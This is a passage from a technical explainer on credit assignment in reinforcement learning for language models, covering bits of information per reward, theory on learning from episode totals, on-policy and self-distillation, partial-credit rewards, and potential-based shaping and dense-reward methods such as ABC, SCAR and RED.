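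The gap is much smaller for short RLHF responses. If the score of a 53-token summary carries 1 bit, it provides 0.019 bits per token, about 1/160 of the 3 bits per token from pretraining.

### Why few bits can be enough

These figures are upper limits, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns against reading too much into them. A model may not learn from all the information it receives, and some bits are more useful than others. For example, whether a solution works matters more than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

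Thinking Machines used the bit count to predict that reinforcement learning would need very few trainable parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. At rank 1, the smallest possible, the correction is a single column multiplied by a single row. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a rank-1 correction has about 3 million trainable parameters in total.

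One run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses each, so its pass-or-fail scores supplied at most 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA performed as well as training all the weights, as Thinking Machines had predicted. This shows that a small change to the model can produce a large gain in accuracy. The experiment does not measure how much the model learned, because LoRA's three million parameters can store far more than 320,000 bits.

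The amount of information a policy needs depends on where it starts. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$. A policy that produced only the model's successful responses, in their original proportions, would always succeed. Its KL divergence from the original model is exactly

$$\log_2\frac1p \text{ bits}.$$

For the film quote that Qwen2-7B initially produced 3.5% of the time, this is 4.8 bits. If the quote were 10 tokens long and the model chose uniformly among 32,000 tokens at each position, it would be 150 bits. Such a model would also get almost no information from its scores, because it would almost never succeed. Pretraining therefore reduces how much information the model needs from the scores and increases how much each score can provide.

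The bits also differ in content. When a model is trained to imitate a 1,000-token solution, much of the information concerns wording and layout, whereas a pass-or-fail score measures only whether the attempt succeeded, which is what the training is meant to improve.

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) compared token-by-token imitation of reference solutions with GRPO using a score for the final answer, both on mathematics. On the training problems, imitation raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts from 29% to 61%, while GRPO raised it to 40%. But on AIME 2025, which was not in the training data, imitation lowered single-attempt accuracy from 51% to 10%, and GRPO raised it to 56%. The model learned more about the training problems from the denser signal of imitation, but its general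 ability declined.

A few relevant bits can be enough in principle, but policy gradients are noisy, so an algorithm may need many episodes to extract them.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that reinforcement learning may improve a model only narrowly because it provides so few bits of information. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects at once, while reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks it trains on without improving it much elsewhere. The low bit count is consistent with this hypothesis but does not establish it, since a small change to a model could still affect many tasks.

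Counting rewards also exaggerates the advantage of a walking robot. Hopper receives up to 1,000 rewards per episode, but Xiao and Jiao found a correlation of 0.92 between consecutive ones. If the correlation falls off geometrically with distance, the 1,000 rewards are worth only about

$$1{,}000\times\frac{1-0.92}{1+0.92}\approx 42$$

independent rewards for estimating the average.

Even those 42 rewards soon contain almost no new information, because the learner can work out the formula from the velocities it observes and the torques it chooses. It still has to learn how the robot's body moves and what makes it fall, but it gets this information from the sequence of states, regardless of when the reward arrives. A language model's transitions provide no comparable information.

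### When a total is enough

An upper limit on information does not determine how many episodes a learner needs. For example, a learner might face a panel of 100 switches, each with one correct position. In every episode, it sets all the switches and then receives feedback.

| Feedback | Episodes needed to find all the correct positions |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong for each switch | 1 |
| Number of correct switches | Between 16 and 101 |
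| Pass only if all are correct | About $6\times10^{29}$ on average |

The count has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits per episode, and finding 100 unknown switch positions takes at least 16 episodes. A simple method is to set the switches at random, then flip one per episode and see whether the count rises or falls, which takes at most 101 episodes. Learning from a total is therefore slower than learning from feedback at every step but still feasible, whereas learning from scratch with only an all-or-nothing result is hopeless.

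Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove a much more general result about totals in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They study offline learning, where the learner works from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Their theorem assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards, each depending only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the learner has a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and that the recorded episodes cover the states and actions that the policies under consideration would visit.

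The method fits step rewards to the totals by least squares, as Liu and colleagues did for walking robots, and then gives them to any algorithm that requires step rewards. With $n$ episodes of $T$ steps and totals between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most about

$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

apart from constants and a factor for the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage ratio $C$ is the largest factor by which the policy visits any state-action pair more often than the recorded data do.

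This kind of coverage is much easier to achieve than coverage of whole episodes. Suppose a task has 20 two-way choices, the data come from random choices, and the state records only the number of choices made so far. A policy that always makes the same 20 choices makes each one twice as often as it appears in the data, so $C=2$. But its complete sequence appears in only about one in a million recorded episodes.

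Covering states and actions is enough because different episodes pass through the same state. Suppose the fitted rewards are too high before some state and too low after it, so the errors cancel in one episode. Another episode may reach that state by a different route, and then the fitted rewards won't add up to its total. Errors that cancel in every possible episode are harmless because they don't change any policy's return.

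This advantage disappears for language models, because two different texts never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues point out that covering every state and action then amounts to covering every complete response. In the example with 20 choices, $C$ rises from 2 to about a million. A network can still learn from similar texts, but the theorem does not show how well. The assumption that the total is a sum of step rewards also restricts little here, since any preference score can be treated as the reward for the last token.

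*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that episode totals can also be enough in online learning, where the policy collects its own data as it trains. Instead of recorded data with good coverage, its main theorem requires that a single distribution of states and actions could cover every policy the learner might choose. The learner also needs sets of candidate reward and value functions rich enough to describe the task. The number of episodes needed then grows in proportion to $T^3$, at most about one factor of $T$ more than for a comparable algorithm with step rewards.

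Their algorithm fits the step rewards and values together, and tries the policy that looks best under the most favorable explanation of the data. Fitting the rewards first and exploring afterwards can fail completely, because the learner may never visit the states that would reveal its mistake. If transitions are deterministic, the algorithm becomes simpler. With $Q^*$ and $V^*$ for the values under the best policy, the total is

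$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_{t+1})\big),$$

so the learner can fit values to the totals without a separate reward function.

Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step task whose rewards depend on $d$ features through a simple formula. With a reward at each step, the number of episodes needed to learn the task grows in proportion to $d^2$, but with only totals, it grows exponentially with $d$. Learning from totals is then as hard as learning a task in which the reward can stay at zero until the action is already close to an unknown best direction. Episodes have only two steps, so delay alone can't explain the difference. The step rewards contain a useful pattern that disappears when the learner sees only their sum.

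*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) examines how much an offline learner loses when it sees only the total reward for each episode. The number of episodes needed to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to $T^4$, where $T$ is the length of the task, compared with a known lower limit of $T^3$ with step rewards. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the data requirement by 16 instead of 8. No algorithm can avoid the extra factor of $T$ in general. It arises even in a task with two actions, deterministic transitions and good coverage, where only the rewards have to be learned.

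If the data are comparisons of whole episodes, the amount of data required still grows as $T^4$, but the constants depend on how people choose. Jia and colleagues prove a bound that grows exponentially with the range of possible totals. When one response is so much better that people almost always choose it, we can learn from the comparisons that it is better, but little about how much better.

Ren and Xie also study tasks that give a reward of 1 only if every step succeeds. The number of episodes needed can then grow as $2^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, again with deterministic transitions and good coverage of states and actions. In the worst case with 20 steps, a learner needs at least 262,144 recorded episodes to bring its expected shortfall below 1/8.

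The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the reward and the data. Jia and colleagues treat a factor of $T$ as a minor penalty, and Ren and Xie prove that the penalty is real. For a 500-token response, the factor would be 500, which would matter a lot in practice. The exponential results apply when the learner needs a pattern that can't be seen in the total, or when the outcome is not a sum.

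A pretrained model can avoid the worst case of an all-or-nothing task. In the chain of 20 choices that Li analyzed, a model that gets each choice right 90% of the time succeeds 12% of the time, compared with about one in a million for random choices. All these theorems describe what suitable algorithms can do with the data, not how well PPO or GRPO does. PPO, for example, failed when rewards for walking were delayed.

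### Learning from a teacher at every token

Splitting a score among tokens adds no human judgment, but a dense signal from another source can contain information that the score lacks. Faster learning may therefore come from better credit assignment, the new information, or both.

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and a teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* uses the logarithm of the ratio as the advantage:

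$$\hat A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

This is the KL term from RLHF with β = 1 and a better model, the teacher, in place of the reference model. If the student assigns a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher assigns it 0.05, the advantage is about −2.3. There is no final score, and each token receives only its own term.

In one example, the student is asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, treats the question as arithmetic, and gives a wrong number. The largest penalties fall on the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning. The final answer gets almost no penalty, since it follows naturally from what the student had already written.

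Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen team in which reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. The distillation teacher could already solve many problems that the student could not, so the two methods differ in what information the feedback contains as well as when it arrives.

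Thinking Machines then ran an experiment with no outside teacher. They trained a base model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, and used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model by distillation. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps. Distillation needed 50 to 100 times less computing power than reinforcement learning, including savings from shorter responses and smaller batches.

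Everything the teacher had learned came from one score per response. The copy did not have to discover the strategy, so the result does not show that token-level credit would have let the original training use 50 times less compute. Thinking Machines interpret reinforcement learning as mainly a search for good strategies, which are quick to copy once found. Their result fits this view, and it also shows that storing what the model had learned did not require many gradient steps.

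*Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the teacher's knowledge matters by training a 1.7-billion-parameter student in three ways. The student reached 75.9% accuracy on the MATH set of mathematics problems when trained directly with GRPO. It reached 79.3% when distilled from an 8-billion-parameter teacher that had already been through reinforcement learning. It scored 7.8 points lower, about 71.5%, when distilled from the same teacher before reinforcement learning.

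Both teachers gave a signal at every token, so the difference of 7.8 points came from what the teacher had learned. A dense signal from the weaker teacher worked worse than one score per response. The ranking was the same for a Llama model and for a Qwen model that learned to write code. Xu and colleagues recommend using scarce labeled problems to train the larger model, which can discover better behavior, and then using dense training to pass that behavior on to the smaller one.

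### Learning from written feedback

A failed program often produces an error message, but standard training reduces it to a score of zero. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduce self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which uses the message to assign credit. The model first writes an answer. It then receives the question again together with the feedback, and recomputes the probability of each token in its original answer. With $f$ for the feedback, the advantage is

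$$\hat A_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

For example, suppose a model is asked for all numbers up to $n$, writes code that includes $n$, and is then told to leave it out. Given this feedback, the tokens that extend the range to $n$ become much less likely, while most of the others barely change. The model acts as its own teacher, using feedback it did not have when it wrote the code.

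On recent competition problems from LiveCodeBench, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 48.8% accuracy when trained with SDPO and 41.2% when trained with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy using a quarter as many generated responses.

Both richer feedback and finer credit contributed to the gain. Hübotter and colleagues tested a version that gave every token the average of the token advantages, so its credit was no finer than GRPO's. It still beat GRPO, so the richer feedback helped on its own. Giving each token its own advantage did better, and a version that also assessed up to 100 alternative tokens at each position did best. Of these comparisons, the one between averaged and separate token advantages comes closest to changing only the timing.

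The content of the feedback also mattered when the method stayed the same. After up to 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only the program's output, 42.6% with only one of the model's own correct solutions, and 48.3% with both. Written feedback helped most clearly on problems the model almost never solved. The model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail score until its first success, but each failed attempt can produce a different error message. SDPO found solutions in a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

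Hübotter and colleagues also tried SDPO on science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a score. The model compared its failed attempts with successful ones from the same group. The scores contained no more information than those for GRPO, so any gain had to come from the model using its existing knowledge to learn more from them. SDPO's average accuracy was 70.2%, and GRPO's was 66.6%. Most of the difference came from chemistry, and in biology SDPO was about three points worse with both models tested.

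SDPO depends on the model's ability to recognize its mistakes. It only slightly outperformed GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Even with token-level feedback, training eventually diverged when the teacher changed as quickly as the student, so the researchers had to keep the teacher more stable.

### Partial credit as tasks get longer

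Fu and colleagues separate the effect of a more detailed score from that of its timing. Their method, progressive point matching, takes a reference solution and lists the intermediate results, or points, that lead to the answer. Let $\phi_k$ be the number of points that a response has reached by the end of segment $k$. The reward for the segment is

$$r_k=\phi_k-\phi_{k-1}.$$

If a response has reached three points after its first segment, seven after its second and still seven after its third, its rewards are 3, 4 and 0. Reaching the correct answer counts as reaching all the points, so a response that takes a different route still gets full credit.

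The rewards add up to the final number of points, so three versions are easy to compare. The first rewards only a correct answer. The second gives partial credit for the points reached, but only at the end. The third gives the same points segment by segment. The table shows the percentage of synthetic mathematics problems solved after training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same number of tokens with each version. Problem length is the fewest steps needed to get from the given facts to the answer.

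| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Correct answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Partial credit at the end | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Partial credit by segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

At length 16, partial credit at the end added 25 points over the pass-or-fail reward, and giving it by segment added another 8. Most of the gain therefore came from new information in the score. At length 24, partial credit at the end did not help, but giving it by segment added 10 points. On the shortest problems, the segment rewards did slightly worse than the pass-or-fail reward.

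A theoretical analysis by Fu and colleagues helps explain why the differences grow. Suppose the model reaches each of $n$ points with probability $p$ once it has reached all the points that one depends on. The gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, which is its average size relative to its random variation, shrinks as $p^{n/2}$ for a pass-or-fail reward but only as $1/\sqrt n$ for partial credit at the end. With $p=0.5$ and $n=24$, these expressions equal about 0.0002 and 0.2. If the points are independent, the ratio for rewards at each step rises with $n$, because each part of the response gets credit only for its own point.

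Partial credit can also favor the wrong policy. Suppose a problem is worth 10 points. One policy always earns nine but never reaches the answer, while another solves the problem 80% of the time and otherwise earns none. Their average rewards are 9 and 8, so training favors the policy that never succeeds. Fu and colleagues prove that if some policy can always reach the answer, partial credit and the pass-or-fail reward have the same best policies. Even then, the two rewards can favor different policies during training, before the optimum is reached.

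Results on real mathematics problems were less clear than on the synthetic ones. Partial credit reached 45.9% accuracy on held-out problems, compared with 44.1% for GRPO. It also did better on HMMT 2025 (37.9% compared with 35.4%), but worse on AIME 2025 (53.5% compared with 56.0%). On problems that the starting model never solved within the training length, partial credit still gave the model something to learn from and outperformed the other methods tested. For these problems, another language model had to judge which points a response had reached. The method also needs a reference solution with identifiable steps, which seldom exists for a summary or a conversational reply.

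## Making step rewards out of a final score

Most summaries and conversational replies have no reference solution, so researchers who want step rewards usually derive them from the preference score. Several methods split this score among the tokens of a response, and their papers cite potential-based shaping as proof that this is safe. For some of these methods, the proof covers the training objective but not how the algorithm estimates the gradient.

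### Potential-based shaping

A potential Φ is a function that assigns a number to each state, such as a rough guess of how well the episode is going. Potential-based shaping adds the discounted change in this number to the reward at each step:

$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that this does not change which policies are best. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

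$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}F_t=\gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1).$$

If the potential of every final state is zero, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains. The policy does not choose the starting state, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in some task.

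The condition that the potential be zero at final states is easy to overlook. Suppose the potential of a partial answer is the number of polite words in it, and there is no discount. The first answer has a score of 2 and five polite words, and the second has a score of 4 and none. If finished answers keep their potential, the totals are 7 and 4, and training favors the worse answer. If the potential drops to zero at the end, the last step subtracts the five points from the first answer, and the totals are 2 and 4.

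With γ and λ both equal to 1, shaping does nothing except subtract a baseline. The added rewards from step $t$ onwards sum to $-\Phi(s_t)$, so the reward-to-go changes from $G_t$ to

$$G_t-\Phi(s_t).$$

The potential $\Phi(s_t)$ does not depend on the action at step $t$, so it can change the noise in the gradient but not its expected value. If half-written answers to a prompt go on to score about 4, a potential of 4 brings the typical reward-to-go to about 0, leaving only the differences between the answers' scores. A potential of −4 raises the typical reward-to-go to about 8 and makes the updates noisier.

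With a critic $\hat V$, the TD residual on the shaped reward is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\big[\hat V+\Phi\big](s_{t+1})-\big[\hat V+\Phi\big](s_t).$$

PPO therefore computes the same advantages as if it had kept the original reward and added Φ to the critic. If λ is below 1, this can reduce the bias or increase it, depending on whether Φ brings the critic closer to the true values. Any benefit should fade during training, because a critic that has fully adapted to the shaped reward predicts $V-\Phi$. Adding Φ then gives $V$, which a critic trained on the original reward would also learn.

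### A test on a running humanoid

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compares potential-based shaping with ordinary bonuses on a simulated MIT Humanoid. The policy takes 38 numbers as input and controls 10 leg joints. The robot gains task reward for following speed and turning commands, and loses it for large torques, jerky movements and failures such as tipping over.

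The researchers then tested three versions of the reward, two of which included bonuses for keeping the torso upright, holding it 0.6 metres high and keeping the legs symmetrical. One version gave the robot these bonuses directly at every step. Another used them as potentials, so the robot received only the change in each bonus from one step to the next. The third had no bonuses.

They trained each version ten times with PPO and compared the results on the task reward alone. All three versions reached similar performance within 1,000 updates. Shaping led to a slightly higher return slightly sooner, a gain the researchers call marginal. It also lowered the variance between the ten runs, which was 0.95 with shaping, 1.91 with direct bonuses and 2.03 with no bonuses.

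Shaping made a bigger difference to tuning. When the researchers varied each bonus's weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, performance changed far less with shaping than with direct bonuses. With a large direct bonus, the policy collected the bonus at the expense of running. The bonus for an upright torso hurt performance the most, because a running robot's torso naturally leans and swings. Even at its tuned weight, the direct bonus for height held the torso at an average of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while the policy trained with shaping ran at 0.639 metres.

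This experiment does not quite meet the theorem's conditions. PPO discounted rewards with γ = 0.99, but Jeon and colleagues used γ = 1 inside the shaping term because a discount there made training unstable. A discount can make the shaping reward negative even when the potential rises. For example, with γ = 0.99, a rise from 0.900 to 0.905 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.900, or about −0.004.

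Without the discount in the shaping term, the potentials no longer cancel exactly. If the potential of final states is zero, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

$$-\Phi(s_1)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

The second term is a direct bonus of 1% of Φ at each step. Even at ten times the original weight, it changes the goal only a tenth as much as a direct bonus of the full Φ would at the original weight. This probably explains much of the robustness.

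The small gain in speed is not surprising, because the humanoid already received a task reward at every step, whereas the methods for language models start from a single score.

### Splitting by attention or by Shapley value

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced attention-based credit (ABC). Preference models are usually Transformers, which build each token's representation from an average of information about other tokens, weighted by what are called attention weights. ABC takes the last layer's attention weights at the position where the model computes the score, rescales them to sum to 1 over the response, and multiplies each by the score to get that token's reward. If the final score is 5 and a token has 10% of the attention, the token receives 0.5. The preference model already computes these weights, so ABC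 adds almost no computation.

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the parts of the response. The method measures how much each part raises the score when added to those already present, and averages this over every order in which the parts could be added. To score an incomplete set of parts, it leaves blanks where the missing parts would be.

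An exact calculation for 20 parts requires about a million scores, one for each subset. Cao and colleagues use an approximation whose computation grows with the square of the number of parts. They also split longer responses into larger parts, going from tokens to phrases to whole sentences. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries, 1,000 steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens and 7 with phrases, and the rewards were comparable.

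Both studies trained models with PPO to write positive film reviews, summarize Reddit posts from TL;DR and give helpful replies to prompts from the Anthropic dataset. They compared their methods with two versions of PPO, one that received the whole score at the end of the response and one that received an equal share of it at every token.

| Study and task | Model | Score at the end | Equal shares | Study's method |
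|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Chan and colleagues, summaries | GPT-J, 6B | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Chan and colleagues, replies | OpenLLaMA, 7B | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Cao and colleagues, reviews | GPT-2 | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Cao and colleagues, summaries | Pythia, 1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Cao and colleagues, replies | OpenLLaMA, 7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

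The figures are preference scores, averaged over training for ABC and measured on test prompts for SCAR, so they can't be compared between the studies. ABC's advantage on summaries is within the margin of error. On the film reviews, ABC matched ordinary PPO's best reward in fewer than half as many steps.

AI judges also preferred the new methods. ABC's replies beat those of ordinary PPO in 69% of comparisons. SCAR beat ordinary PPO in 61.2% of comparisons on summaries and 56.3% on replies. SCAR also beat ABC in 60.3% of comparisons on summaries and 54.9% on replies.

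Equal shares did almost as well as ABC in Chan and colleagues' test on replies, although they contain no information about which tokens matter. One likely reason is PPO's usual λ of 0.95. In a response of 150 tokens, with a critic that gives every prefix the same value, a score at the end has a weight of $0.95^{149}$, or about 0.05%, in the first token's advantage. If every token receives 1/150 of the score, the total weight in that advantage is about 13%. Even an arbitrary split therefore makes up for some of what λ discards. However, equal shares did worse than a score at the end in the other study's test on replies, so this benefit is not reliable.

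### Splitting by changes in the score

A simpler method is to run the preference model on the growing text and reward each token for the change it makes. This is the approach of Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*:

$$c_t=R_\phi(x,y_{\le t})-R_\phi(x,y_{<t}).$$

If the score rises from 0.3 to 0.8 when the model writes "Yes", that token receives a reward of 0.5. The rewards for all the tokens add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone, and the prompt's score is the same for every response to it.

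Li and colleagues compared RED with PPO and ABC on questions from the Nectar dataset and on TL;DR summaries. The table gives each method's average preference score, followed by the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred its output to that of the fine-tuned starting model.

| Data and model | PPO | PPO with ABC | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA-7B | 1.46; 33.5% | −0.43; 28.5% | 3.48; 59.5% |
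| Nectar, LLaMA3-8B | 3.97; 38.0% | 2.48; 28.0% | 5.63; 44.5% |
| Nectar, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16; 28.5% | Not tested | 4.50; 33.5% |
| TL;DR, LLaMA-7B | 0.22; 56.5% | 0.15; 60.5% | 0.22; 65.5% |
| TL;DR, LLaMA3-8B | 1.88; 79.0% | 1.68; 78.5% | 1.99; 78.5% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62; 61.5% | Not tested | 1.67; 67.0% |

RED had the highest preference score in every row, although its lead on TL;DR with LLaMA-7B was negligible. GPT-4's judgments were less consistent. For LLaMA3-8B on Nectar, RED raised the win rate by 6.5 points but also the loss rate by 6, because there were fewer ties. ABC scored below ordinary PPO wherever the researchers tested it, contradicting Chan and colleagues' results. Li and colleagues suggest that attention does not show which tokens determined the score.

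RED relies on a preference model's scores for partial responses, but ordinary preference models learn only from complete ones. In the Reddit summary scored by Huang and colleagues, the model's output fell by about 2 points over the first few tokens. RED would turn this fall into a penalty, even though no human judgment supports it. In Zhang (2025), *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, one of the researchers behind SCAR criticizes methods that score partial text for this reason. But SCAR also scores incomplete text, with blanks in place of the missing parts, and Cao and colleagues list the assumption that such scores are meaningful among its limitations. Nikulkov's method trains a preference model to predict the final score at each token, which could make RED's shares more meaningful.

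### From sentences to tokens

People judge claims, instructions and tone more readily than single tokens, so splitting the score directly among tokens may mostly pass on errors in the preference model. *S2T-RLHF* divides the score among sentences first. It makes up to three altered versions of each sentence by deleting one content word at a time, then estimates the sentence's influence from the changes in the score and in the sentence's internal representation. A bargaining rule turns these estimates into shares. A small network, trained together with the policy, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

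In practice, these shares do not become step rewards. They rescale the advantage $A$ of the whole response:

$$\hat A_t=A\,\Big[(1-\mu)+\mu\,\operatorname{clip}\Big(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's share, $\bar w$ is the average share, and μ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the adjustment. With μ = 0.5 and no clipping, a token with twice the average share has an advantage of $1.5A$. Shares cannot be negative, so training on a good response still makes all its tokens more likely, including any mistakes.

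The main experiment trained Gemma-2-9B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a 2-billion-parameter preference model. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, S2T-RLHF won about 53% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 36.5%. It won 51.5% and lost 38.0% against ABC, and won about 48% and lost 43.1% against SCAR. With a 7-billion-parameter preference model as the judge, its margin over SCAR was only about 2 points. The two-stage split also beat versions that used only sentences or only tokens.

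### One score, two splits

An invented example shows how the choice of method affects learning. A reply consists of the set-up for a joke, a neutral aside, a rude remark and an ending. The preference model scores an empty reply at 0, subtracts 1 for the rude remark and ignores the aside. The set-up and the punchline are worth 4 together but nothing alone, so a reply that ends with the punchline scores 3. The language model could instead end with a useful tip, which is worth 3 on its own, and the reply would then score 2.

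| Part | Punchline, change in score | Punchline, Shapley value | Tip, change in score | Tip, Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Aside | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rude remark | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ending | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The Shapley value gives the set-up half the credit for the joke because, in half of the possible orders, the set-up comes after the punchline and completes the pair. This seems a fairer description of the finished reply than giving the punchline all 4 points.

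Training on Shapley values leads to the wrong choice of ending. The model has already written the set-up when it chooses between the punchline and the tip. If each step's reward is the change in score, the punchline gets a reward of 4 and the tip gets 3, so training favors the better reply by the correct margin of 1 point. With Shapley values, the punchline gets 2 and the tip gets 3, so training favors the worse reply. A critic cannot correct this because it subtracts the same baseline from both rewards.

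In two of their three tasks, Cao and colleagues kept 20% of the score at the end and split the rest. In this example, the punchline would then earn 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 and the tip 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, so the order would still be wrong.

### Why equal totals are not enough

In the example, both splits add up to the correct score for each reply, so every policy has the same expected return as before and the best policy is unchanged. Cao and colleagues prove this for SCAR. But a policy-gradient method also has to estimate which way to change the policy, and equal totals do not guarantee that this estimate is right.

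Let $c_1,\dots,c_T$ be shares that add up to the score $R$. With γ and λ both equal to 1, the credit for token $t$ is the sum of the shares from that token onwards:

$$\sum_{k\ge t}c_k=R-\sum_{k<t}c_k.$$

Giving every token the whole score $R$ yields the correct expected gradient. Subtracting the earlier shares is harmless if they are already fixed when the model chooses token $t$, because they then act as a baseline. If they depend on token $t$ or on later text, they no longer average out. With $g_t$ for the direction that makes token $t$ more likely, the expected gradient is wrong by

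$$-\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t\sum_{k<t}c_k\Big].$$

Liu and colleagues stated this condition for control tasks in 2019, so they built their reward network to use only the past. RED also meets it, because each token's share depends only on the text up to that token. RED is potential-based shaping in which the potential is the preference model's score of the text so far, and is zero once the response is complete. The last shaping term then removes the score that ordinary RLHF gives at the end.

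ABC does not meet the condition. It multiplies the final score by attention weights that the preference model computes after reading the whole response, so an early token's share depends on everything that follows. Chan and colleagues present ABC as potential-based shaping, but their potential contains the score of the finished response. That score is a function of the text so far only if the model always completes a given text the same way, for example by always choosing its most likely token. During reinforcement learning, the model samples its tokens, so the same partial text can lead to different final scores.

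Splitting the final score in proportion to attention can also give a poor ending more credit than a good one. Suppose a response with a good ending scores 2 and the ending gets 20% of the attention, while a response with a poor ending scores 1 and the ending gets 80%. The good ending then receives 0.4 and the poor one 0.8.

The size of this bias depends on which tokens get the most attention. In one film review that Cao and colleagues show, ABC gives much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to the early words. The bias is small in such cases, but the step rewards also differ little from a single score at the end.

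Equal shares also fail, but more predictably. For responses of fixed length $T$, the rewards from token $t$ onward add up to $(T-t+1)/T$ of the final score, so the token's expected gradient is that fraction of the correct size. In a 100-token response, the first token has full weight and the last has 1%. This weighting can reverse the overall direction of an update that helps late tokens but harms early ones.

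| Method | Do the shares add up to the score? | Are earlier shares fixed before later text? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Yes | No, they depend on the final score and length |
| ABC | Yes | No |
| SCAR | Yes | No |
| RED | Yes, apart from a constant for each prompt | Yes |
| S2T-RLHF | Yes, but it uses them to rescale the advantage | No |
| Learned segment rewards | No | Almost, but their normalization uses the final number of segments |

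S2T-RLHF has a slightly different problem. It doesn't subtract earlier shares, but it multiplies each token's advantage by a weight that depends on the whole response, so the expected gradient favors whatever receives a large weight. The baseline inside $A$ can also bias the gradient, because the weight can depend on the token the model chose.

ABC and SCAR still beat ordinary PPO in their own experiments. A λ below 1 with a poor critic also biases the gradient, so a split that brings some of the score closer to the early tokens may remove more bias than it adds. Comparing the average gradient under each split with the gradient from the whole score, on the same large set of responses, would show whether it does.

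Li and colleagues tested how well RED tolerates inaccurate shares. They added random noise to each token's share and subtracted the sum of the noise from the last token's share, so the total stayed the same. Even when the noise was as large as the variation in the shares, RED beat PPO with the score given at the end. But the noise did not depend on the text, so it could not introduce the bias described here. The test shows that errors unrelated to later tokens do little harm.

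RED's good results also need an explanation, because shaping with γ and λ equal to 1 only changes the baseline. With λ below 1, shaping amounts to adding the preference model's running score to the critic. If the critic starts at zero, the first advantages are the same as in ordinary PPO with a critic initialized from the preference model, which is already common practice. RED then differs only in keeping the running score fixed while the critic learns to correct it. Its gains must therefore come from a λ below 1, easier learning for the critic, or chance.

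The same reasoning applies to the small gains that Li and colleagues report for RED with RLOO. If RLOO gives every token the total for the whole response, splitting the score has no effect, because the total changes only by the prompt's score, which cancels when RLOO compares responses to the same prompt. Any real gain must come from giving tokens separate credit.

### Step rewards that change the goal

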